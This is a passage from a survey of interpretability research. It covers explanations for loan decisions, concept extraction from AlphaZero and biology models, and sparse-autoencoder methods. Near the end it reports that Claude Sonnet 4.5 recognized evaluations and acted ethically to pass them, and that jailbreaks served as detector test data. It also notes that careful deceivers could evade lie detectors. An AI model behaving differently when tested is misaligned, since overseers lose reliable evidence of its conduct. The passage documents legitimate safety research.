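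Bordt and colleagues demonstrated the problem by applying four methods to one prediction about one person, using the same model, data and 12 features each time. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first feature, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, ranked the ninth feature highest. This shows that a lender could choose between explanations, though not that lenders do so. The worked example suggests that it would be easy. A lender worried about complaints over its treatment of debt could tell every refused applicant how much more income they needed, and each statement would be true.

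Bordt and colleagues argue that checking the explanations doesn't solve the problem. An examiner who sees only a decision and its explanation can check little more than whether the two are consistent, while one who can run the model can test it for discrimination directly and no longer needs the explanations. They conclude that if society is unwilling to give lenders this much discretion, it should require interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

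Wachter and colleagues' proposal is a partial reply. A counterfactual is a definite claim about what the model would have done, whereas two attribution methods can disagree without either being clearly wrong. Anyone with access to the model can check the counterfactual, and an applicant who pays off the $5,000 and applies again also tests it, unless the model has changed in the meantime. Giving several counterfactuals also leaves the lender less room to be selective. This reply works best when the applicant wants to change the outcome. The lender's interests are then not entirely opposed to the applicant's, since it earns money from applicants who become creditworthy.

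The reply is weaker when the applicant wants to contest the decision. A lender whose model used race could choose true counterfactuals that change only income. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that such counterfactuals are not evidence that race was irrelevant.

CK's case partly supports Bordt and colleagues. The company resisted disclosure, and what it told her apparently contradicted how it had rated her. But the contradiction came to light because she could compare that information with the refusal, so even a poor explanation gave her something to contest. Under the ruling, a company can no longer keep the relevant information from everyone by calling it a trade secret. Because it must describe what it "actually applied", it would also struggle to defend a LIME approximation that only roughly matched its model. But the remedy depends on persistence that few people would show over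 a €10 phone contract. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the ruling from Luxembourg.

The two sides largely agree on how to detect discrimination. Bordt and colleagues would rather test decisions than explanations, and Wachter and colleagues write that large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to find systematic bias. A regulator that can compare thousands of applicants can detect a pattern that no single applicant's explanation would reveal. The Vienna expert's request for a year of scores would have allowed a small check of this kind. Because those scores belong to other people, the ruling would require the company to give them to the regulator or court, which would decide what CK could see.

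## Scientists: explanations that should yield new knowledge

A biologist studying a protein model usually hopes that it has learned something about proteins that nobody has noticed yet, and has little interest in the model itself. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), who looked inside a protein model for this reason, call this approach "studying the model to study the biology". A refused loan applicant, by contrast, needs a true account of the lender's model, because that model made the decision.

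An explanation for a scientist has to be right about both the model and the world. Researchers can check its claims about the world without the model, by running an experiment, looking at new data or seeing whether experts get better at their work.

### Getting chess concepts out of AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that the program's network represents many human chess concepts, although it was not trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

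AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that a preferred line contains more of some concept, such as active pieces, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. They searched for the vector v that solves

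minimize Σ |vᵢ|, such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activity of one layer of the network t moves into the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is its activity at the same point in a rejected line. Apart from the trivial answer in which v is all zeros, minimizing the sum keeps most entries of v at zero, so the concept stays simple. If the preferred line works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. At that gap, the stronger player scores about 61%.

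Many of the resulting vectors were no use to a student, because they fitted only one position or described something every strong player knows. Schut and colleagues removed these with two filters.

The first filter tested whether a concept was *teachable*. For each concept, the researchers collected positions that fitted its vector and chose as the "student" an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. The student learned much more from these positions than from randomly chosen positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

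The second filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main patterns in the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games, and then from the patterns during human games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. However, this filter measures what people play, which can differ from what they know. A grandmaster may know an idea but avoid it because it looks unsound.

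### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The students in the final test were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
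|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to that same square. This seemingly pointless detour matters because the pawn's move weakens the enemy king, so several moves later White can give up the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn's move, White would be lost. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only loosely in words, so the grandmaster had to learn it from examples.

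Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because scores changed by whole puzzles, and eight rises, three ties and two falls with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement may still be real, but its cause is harder to establish.

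The study had no control group, which could have studied AlphaZero's lines from randomly chosen positions. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, the second set could have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, but argue that world champions do this anyway. The researchers did compare the concepts with random positions when they taught the student networks, so the evidence that the concepts helped is good for the networks but much weaker for people.

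An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than the grandmasters, so agreeing with it is a reasonable sign of better chess, but nobody tested whether the grandmasters won more games or remembered the ideas a month later.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) place the chess study among the most concrete and best validated uses of interpretability. The study went further than most by testing real experts on new problems. Schut and colleagues are more cautious and call it a proof of concept. It shows that grandmasters can agree with AlphaZero more often after studying its play, but not how much the extracted concepts contributed.

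### Matching features to known biology

Biology has large databases of facts collected by laboratories and experts, though it has no equivalent of AlphaZero's move for grading answers. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used one such database, Swiss-Prot, to study ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. They applied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features, and checked which features were active at labeled parts of proteins.

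They scored each match by combining precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall inside the labeled region. Recall is normally the share of the region that the feature covers, but this would penalize very specific features. One feature marked only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011 and its F1 was 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature marked any part of it, which raised this feature's recall and F1 to 1. The change is sensible for finding domains, but a high score then doesn't mean that the feature covers the whole domain.

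By this measure, up to 2,548 features per layer matched a known concept with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 of the model's original neurons. The features covered 143 concepts, while the neurons covered only 15. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the analysis, no features matched the biological concepts, though hundreds still responded to single types of amino acid. The matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned in training.

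Rediscovering known facts is evidence that the method works, but scientists want new ones. One feature responded to a pattern called the Nudix motif. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, lists the motif in the remaining protein. The feature therefore pointed to a missing label in Swiss-Prot, but the fact was already known to biologists. Another feature suggested new binding sites in bacterial enzymes, but Simon and Zou say these sites still need validation.

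They conclude that apparent false alarms "often indicate missing annotations", but support this with only a few selected examples. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) count more systematically on a related problem. They used DNA models to search 80 bacterial genomes for prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's. Two or more models flagged 305 regions missing from the reference list. A manual review rated 22 of these (7%) as likely prophages and 92 (30%) as possible ones. Most of the rest had weak signs of a virus or were other kinds of mobile DNA.

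The same study tested a claim about Evo 2, a large model of DNA whose developers had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature associated with prophages. Lindsey and colleagues found that in some genomes the feature activated cleanly at the prophages, while in others its signal was noisy or appeared in the wrong places. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity scored 0.680, and the best conventional search tool scored about 0.79. The feature tracks prophages to a useful degree, which is impressive because nobody trained it to. But calling it a "prophage feature" overstates its reliability, and a biologist who only wants to find prophages would do better with the conventional tool.

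Laboratory measurements offer a stricter test than database labels. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared such measurements, which weren't used in training, with model features that matched known functions. Proteins lost more function when a mutation silenced one of these features at more positions. This links the model's features to measured protein function, but it confirms the importance of known functional sites and doesn't reveal a new mechanism.

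### A possible blood signal for Alzheimer's disease

The interpretability company Goodfire came closer to a new finding with Pleiades, a DNA model built by Prima Mente. Blood contains short fragments of DNA from dead cells, and Prima Mente had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments in a group of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, chemical marks on the DNA. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers used a sparse autoencoder to trace most of the classifier's performance to nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length.

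The researchers then tested fragment length without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. Their new classifier was a simple weighted sum of these 11. They tested it on 25 people from a separate study and compared it with classifiers built in the same way from other measurements.

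| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without the disease, so guessing gives 0.5. Fragment length did better than guessing, but the intervals overlap too much to establish that it beats methylation. The full classifier failed to detect Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it wasn't picking up brain disease in general.

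Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). The company's technical account supports a weaker claim. There, Goodfire describes an early proof of concept and warns that fragment length may reflect either the disease or the way the data was collected. Larger studies were under way when the account was published. For now, the finding is a good reason to measure fragment length in more patients.

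### Faithful to the model, wrong about the world

That warning describes the main danger for scientists. LIME's explanation that the wolf classifier relied on snow was faithful, and it helped a developer by exposing a fault, but a zoologist who read it as a finding about wolves would have learned something false. The mistake is obvious with wolves, but with DNA fragments nobody knows in advance which patterns are spurious. If one clinic handled most of the patients' blood and another most of the healthy people's, fragment length might depend on the clinic, and a perfectly faithful explanation would still point to fragment length.

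A model can also learn a real pattern that means something different from what the scientist assumes. If two genes are active together, one may control the other, or a third may control both. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. Their features were well organized by biological pathway and by which proteins interact, but contained very little information about which genes control which. A control experiment with several tissues found signs of this information for more regulatory genes, but still only 5 of 48.

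In a second paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov switched off individual features and measured how later features in the model responded, which gave him a map of 96,892 causal links between features. He then compared the map's predictions with experiments that silenced genes in living cells. The predictions had the right direction 56.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Intervening on a model reveals causes inside the model, which may be almost unrelated to causes in a cell.

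Conversely, an explanation can be right about the world and wrong about the model, as Clancey's medical restatement of MYCIN's rules was. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, gives a modern example. In some protein models, up to 63% of the strongest attention weights link pairs of amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. But this doesn't prove that the models use the protein's shape to make predictions.

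For a scientist, this error does less harm than an artifact, because an experiment can confirm a hypothesis wherever it came from. But a model's accuracy is evidence for a hypothesis only if the model relies on the pattern the hypothesis describes; otherwise, the hypothesis is an ordinary guess.

### What scientists ask for

Review articles in biology tend to treat explanations as a source of hypotheses. *From Prediction to Mechanism*, on plants and their microbes, states that explainable AI does not uncover mechanisms directly. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* recommends that researchers check explanations against established knowledge and against tests that remove parts of the model, then use them to design experiments.

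*Machine learning for the prediction of gram-negative bacterial secreted effectors* reviews models that predict which proteins bacteria release to act on other cells. Laboratories have confirmed many of the predicted proteins, but have seldom tested the reasons that explanation methods gave for the predictions. Those reasons need separate testing because a model's prediction can be correct even when the reason behind it is wrong. The review proposes altering the amino acids that a model identifies as important and checking whether they help the protein interact with the bacterium's export machinery.

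An explanation must be specific to be testable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a language model propose a biological label for each feature of a model that predicts protein structures, then converts the label into the falsifiable prediction it implies. The label "related to binding" would be hard to refute, but "active only where the protein binds zinc" could be refuted by one protein where the feature is active elsewhere.

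Checking explanations against established knowledge favors those that repeat what biologists already believe, which is a drawback for scientists seeking new knowledge. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* recommends the check as a way to judge whether a model is reliable and to avoid being misled by artifacts in the data, but fragment length would have done badly on it. New data is a better test of a surprising claim, provided that someone else collected it in a different way. The 25 people in the Alzheimer's test came from a study with a different method of diagnosis, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of the first group's data. A larger sample from the original source would have narrowed the intervals but left any such quirk in place.

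### Starting with an interpretable model

Scientists could avoid some of this work by building interpretable models from the start, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. *Computational prediction of replication origins*, a review of methods for finding where cells begin copying their DNA, notes that older models based on known sequence patterns give explicit hypotheses about where particular proteins attach. SHAP scores for newer networks can be unstable or misleading when features are strongly correlated, which is common in biological data. *Central Dogma Transformer II* argues that opacity may be acceptable in exchange for accuracy in other fields, but not in biology, where the goal is to know why a cell responds. It calls for models that expose regulatory structure researchers can test in the lab.

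This argument is strongest when scientists already know which quantities matter and want to know how they combine, and weaker when they want to find a quantity nobody has considered. A chess model restricted to named concepts could not have represented the bishop's detour, which Schut and colleagues struggled to put into words. Interpretable models can also learn artifacts. If the clinic affects fragment length, a short formula fitted to the same data will include fragment length too, although a reader may notice the problem sooner.

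The Alzheimer's project used both approaches. The researchers looked inside a large opaque model to decide what to measure, then built a simple model with 11 measurements that a doctor could inspect and other laboratories could test. They might have found the same signal by fitting simple models to every kind of measurement from the start, and cancer researchers were already studying fragment length. But nobody had tried it systematically for Alzheimer's, and the researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

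## Mechanistic interpretability written for other researchers

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability mostly want to understand how a model's internal representations and computations produce its behavior, whereas the teams that studied chess and Alzheimer's disease looked inside a model to learn about those subjects. Most readers of mechanistic interpretability research do the same kind of work themselves, and this has shaped both the tools researchers build and how they test them.

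### From image networks to language models

The field grew out of articles in *Distill*, an online publication about machine learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 2017 studies that visualized what the parts of an image network respond to. Between March 2020 and April 2021, researchers at OpenAI followed these with the *Circuits* articles. They described neurons that detect curves, for example, and traced the weights connecting them to neurons that detect more complex shapes. A *circuit* is a connected set of such parts that performs a task.

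Saphra and Wiegreffe report in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that Chris Olah, the lead author of the first *Circuits* article, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which Adebayo's sanity checks and similar studies had brought into doubt. Researchers from the group then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. In 2021 they compared their work to turning a compiled program back into source code, a goal that appeals mainly to programmers.

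One of the best-known findings in mechanistic interpretability explains how a language model continues the sequence ABABA with B. The model uses *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads locate an earlier A, and others retrieve whatever came after it. The finding is useful to someone studying language models, but it doesn't explain how the model detects that the text is repeating.

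Until mid-2023, researchers shared most of this work on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing it because they feared it would help people build dangerous AI. As a result, little of the field's work appeared in academic databases. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) found 23 publications from 2024 on mechanistic interpretability and machine learning in Web of Science, compared with 960 on interpretable machine learning.

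### Four meanings and two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use "mechanistic" in four ways:

- for work that identifies the causes, inside a network, of its outputs;
- for any work that looks inside a network;
- for work by members of the community that formed around the *Circuits* articles;
- for all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Someone who finds that a neuron tends to be active on verbs meets the second definition but not the first, and whether they meet the third depends on which researchers they work with.

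The third meaning exists because researchers in natural language processing were already studying the internals of language models. They had published such work since at least 2016 and had held a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. Many of the newcomers were from outside the field and did not know this literature. Often they had come because they worried about risks from advanced AI.

As a result, researchers repeated earlier work. One popular guide credited a 2022 paper with *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from a different input, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Established researchers also complained that newcomers were reinventing *probing*, which uses a simple classifier to extract a piece of information from a network's activity. They had learned to use probes carefully, because badly designed ones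 could appear to find more information in random representations than in trained ones.

Saphra and Wiegreffe both published in the older community, and much of their evidence comes from complaints on social media, so it doesn't show how much effort the split wasted. They also credit the newcomers with bringing energy and money to the whole field. By late 2026, Barez and colleagues were describing the two communities as converging under the newer name.

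### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher who tries to read a network neuron by neuron soon finds that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover these concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe a typical version, which works as follows:

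1. Run the language model on some text and record the activity x at one layer. This is a list of numbers for each *token*, a word or piece of a word.
2. An *encoder* multiplies x by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and sets every result below a threshold to zero. This gives z, which has one value for each feature and is mostly zeros.
3. A *decoder* gives each feature a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as x. It multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds them up, along with another constant, to give x̂, a reconstruction of x.
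4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each one, like the penalty for each rule in CORELS.

Suppose x has only two numbers, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The SAE can reconstruct the activity (4, 3) exactly by giving the first two features values of 4 and 3, for a penalty of 2λ, or by giving the third feature a value of 5, for a penalty of only λ. Training therefore favors the third feature. This is why an SAE has many more features than x has numbers.

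Now suppose the activity is (4, 0.5). Using only the first feature leaves an error of 0.5² = 0.25, for a total of 0.25 + λ. Adding the second feature removes the error and makes the total 2λ, which is lower only if λ is below 0.25. With a higher λ, the SAE leaves out the second feature and loses the 0.5, even if someone else needs to know it.

This training doesn't label the features, so researchers usually have a language model read the texts that activate a feature and write a label for it, such as "baseball". They can also *steer* the model being studied by setting the feature to a high value while it generates text, which should make it talk about baseball.

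### Measures for someone who browses features

Researchers usually judge an SAE by three measures, none of which involves an outside user's task:

- *L0* is the average number of active features per token. In the SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen used, it was about 10 or 11 out of 131,000.
- *Loss recovered* is the share of the model's performance that survives when x̂ replaces x. Suppose the model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with x̂, and 10 with the layer's activity deleted. The SAE then recovers (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2.0) = 95%. The figure sounds high partly because deleting a layer does so much damage.
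- *Auto-interpretability* tests the label. A language model reads the label and estimates how strongly the feature responds to a new set of texts. The score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the feature's real values.

These measures suit a researcher who types a sentence into Neuronpedia, a website that lists labeled features, to see which ones are active. A low L0 keeps the list short, a good label saves the researcher from reading dozens of examples, and a high loss recovered suggests that the list isn't missing much. Google DeepMind expected an early set of its notes on SAEs to interest mostly "other mech interp practitioners, especially those working with SAEs". A company that wants to block dangerous requests needs to know how many it would miss, which none of the three measures shows.

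The measures have problems even for researchers. An average auto-interpretability score counts every feature equally, however often it is active. An SAE could therefore score well because thousands of its features each respond to one pair of words, even if a few meaningless features do nearly all the reconstruction.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, their reconstruction and auto-interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. High scores therefore do not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. The older community had found a similar problem with probes, as had Adebayo with saliency maps. Simon and Zou's comparison with known biology did distinguish a trained protein model from a shuffled one, so checking against outside facts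 can reveal a failure that these scores do not.

A language model's true features are unknown, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activity in ways that matter, but with it researchers can check directly whether an SAE finds the right features.

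### Steering a model, compared with asking it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods with prompting, the simplest way to make a language model talk about a topic such as baseball, and with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples. They took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features and tested two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model.

Each method had to work a concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

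3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a harmonic mean of 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text, using AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | 0.615 | Not tested |
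| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen using examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | Not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means takes the average activity on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. It beat SAEs on both tasks and uses far less compute.

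The average steering score for SAEs was 0.165. An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so at least 83% of the answers got a zero on at least one criterion.

Poor labels explain much of the failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues chose features using labeled examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but was still only about as good as counting words. Steering did not improve. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that better labels might help SAEs. Unlike SAEs, their own method can only find concepts that someone has already named.

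Jørgensen and Hansen tested better labels in 2026. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and matched SAE features to the tags. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per site and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several sites, the SAEs then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still not as well as prompting.

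Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal. It shows that some SAE features can steer a model well, but they chose concepts for which the SAE had a good feature. Someone with a practical task starts with the concept, whether or not the SAE has a good feature for it. They also call steering "controlled damage" that is less useful in production, and suggest that SAEs could still interest researchers, who can use steering to check whether a feature's label is right.

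### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on detecting chatbot users who intend harm. They wanted a task that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, SAEs should already make something new possible.

The baseline was a *linear probe*, which classifies a request by a weighted sum of all the numbers in a layer's activity. The SAE version used a weighted sum of one or a few features. Smith and colleagues expected the SAE version to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental clues.

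They trained both on 4,046 requests, some of which included *jailbreaks*, wording designed to get around a model's refusals. They then tested both on 3,850 requests from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the harmless requests looked harmful, such as one asking how many words a dangerous instruction contained.

The linear probe was almost perfect on the new requests, with an AUROC of 0.999. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they also handled new requests of a familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

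Part of the problem was that the SAEs discarded useful information, as in the (4, 0.5) example. Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the reconstructed activity x̂. It scored 0.002 lower than the probe trained on x for familiar kinds of request, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. An SAE can therefore appear to preserve nearly everything on familiar data and still discard information that a user needs in a new situation.

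The SAEs did help the researchers themselves. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could identify misleading patterns of this kind about as well as SAEs.

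Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test the main claims for SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not produce a classifier that works better on unfamiliar data. He also considers a linear probe used only as a classifier to be an ordinary baseline rather than interpretability. He therefore sees the result as evidence against the need for interpretability on this task more than as evidence against SAEs.

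His objection is reasonable if the question is whether SAEs describe models correctly. The model may have no single concept that matches what people mean by harmful intent, as Smith and colleagues also acknowledge. But the reason the SAE did worse makes no difference to a company choosing a detector. This experiment, together with negative results elsewhere, including AxBench, led Smith and colleagues to make SAE research a lower priority.

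### A benchmark for the researchers' own tasks

Mechanistic interpretability researchers also lacked a fair way to compare methods on their own tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with two such tasks. The first is to find the circuit behind a behavior, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The second is to find where a model represents a particular variable.

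To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues give every part outside it the activity that part would have on an altered sentence with a different answer. They then calculate

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the altered sentence's answer. N is the whole network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every part replaced. If m is 6 for the network, 4 for the circuit and −2 with every part replaced, the circuit's faithfulness f is 6/8, or 0.75.

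Researchers had used scores like this for two purposes, so the benchmark has a separate measure for each. The first averages f over circuits of many sizes, and higher is better. It suits someone looking for the parts that make a model good at a task. The second averages the distance between f and 1, and lower is better. It suits someone who wants to describe what the model actually does, including its mistakes. A circuit can have an f above 1 if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, which improves its result on the first measure but worsens it on the second.

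A method that learns from labeled examples of the variable did best on the second task. SAE features did no better than the network's original neurons, even though researchers invented this task for tools like SAEs.

Methods for finding circuits have improved since then. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that drew four teams with ten methods. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, combining several methods raised the average f for a small model, Qwen 2.5, from 1.63 to 1.88. For GPT-2, the distance from 1 fell from 0.03 to 0.02, compared with 0.75 for a randomly chosen circuit. The gains were uneven. On a multiple-choice task, one entry scored 0.45, where an older method had reached 0.09. The only team that competed on finding variables also made significant gains.

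The contest took place at the workshop that the older language-processing community founded, a good sign that the two communities now compare their results. It provides evidence of progress at locating mechanisms in small, artificial tasks, but it was not designed to test whether knowing the mechanism helps anyone repair or monitor a model.

### Who builds on the findings

Mosbach and colleagues (2024) studied how other papers cite interpretability research. According to Orgad and colleagues, the study found that the research's influence is mostly conceptual. Most citations do not credit it with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. This suggests that interpretability papers mainly give other researchers ideas, although counting citations would miss an engineer who uses a finding without publishing anything.

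Orgad and colleagues attribute this partly to incentives. Conferences accept papers for new methods without requiring an application, and reviewers may dismiss applications as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough.

The usual defense is that basic science needs time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers must solve many problems with their methods before most practical benefits can arrive. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka want researchers to treat models as systems worth understanding, not only as tools. Orgad and colleagues, who want more practical work, still call exploratory research "imperative". They cite a 2021 study that described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory. The study proposed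 no specific use, but it helped inspire later methods for editing the facts a model stores.

There is also a good argument for writing for researchers first. The methods still make errors that only someone who can access the model and rerun the analysis is likely to catch. A doctor who saw a convincing feature label could not tell that a model with random weights might have produced an equally convincing one. MYCIN's rule traces suited programmers for a similar reason.

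But this argument doesn't justify judging methods only by L0, loss recovered and auto-interpretability. Researchers ran all the tests that exposed the weaknesses of SAEs, mostly for other researchers, so writing for researchers doesn't prevent demanding tests. Basic research can also use a practical task as a check without promising a product, as the Google DeepMind team did. Smith and colleagues still consider further work on SAEs valuable, but they advise researchers to spend less effort improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more effort finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

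## Mechanistic interpretability for safety teams and auditors

In December 2025, nine months after finding that sparse autoencoders did poorly at detecting harmful requests, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that its overall goal had changed from reverse-engineering neural networks as completely as possible to helping solve safety problems. The team would now start from those problems and judge methods by whether they helped to solve them (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Both changes bring in a new audience of people who must make decisions about a particular model, such as whether to release it or what to do after it misbehaves.

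### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which tested the model for *misaligned* behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with what the developers intend. The rate of such behavior had fallen to 0%, but only because the model had become good at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one indicating a test and the other a conversation with a real user. The difference between the two is a *steering vector*. When the researchers subtracted it from the model's activity during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

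The auditors needed the model to act as it would in ordinary use, and didn't need to know how it recognized a test. Nanda and colleagues point out that Lindsey's team understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and that SAEs did no better than this one subtraction. They also note that it is hard to show in such experiments that the model's behavior changed because it no longer recognized the test, and not because the subtraction had side effects.

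The DeepMind team plans its own projects in a similar way. It starts with a "North Star", a goal that would help the world prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). One such goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the team chooses a *proxy task*, here suppressing the behavior in a current model. A proxy task is worthwhile if success would convince the researchers that they had made progress toward the North Star. Success can still be misleading, though. For example, a lie detector could get a perfect score when tested on models that write "I should lie now", yet miss every model that deceives more carefully.

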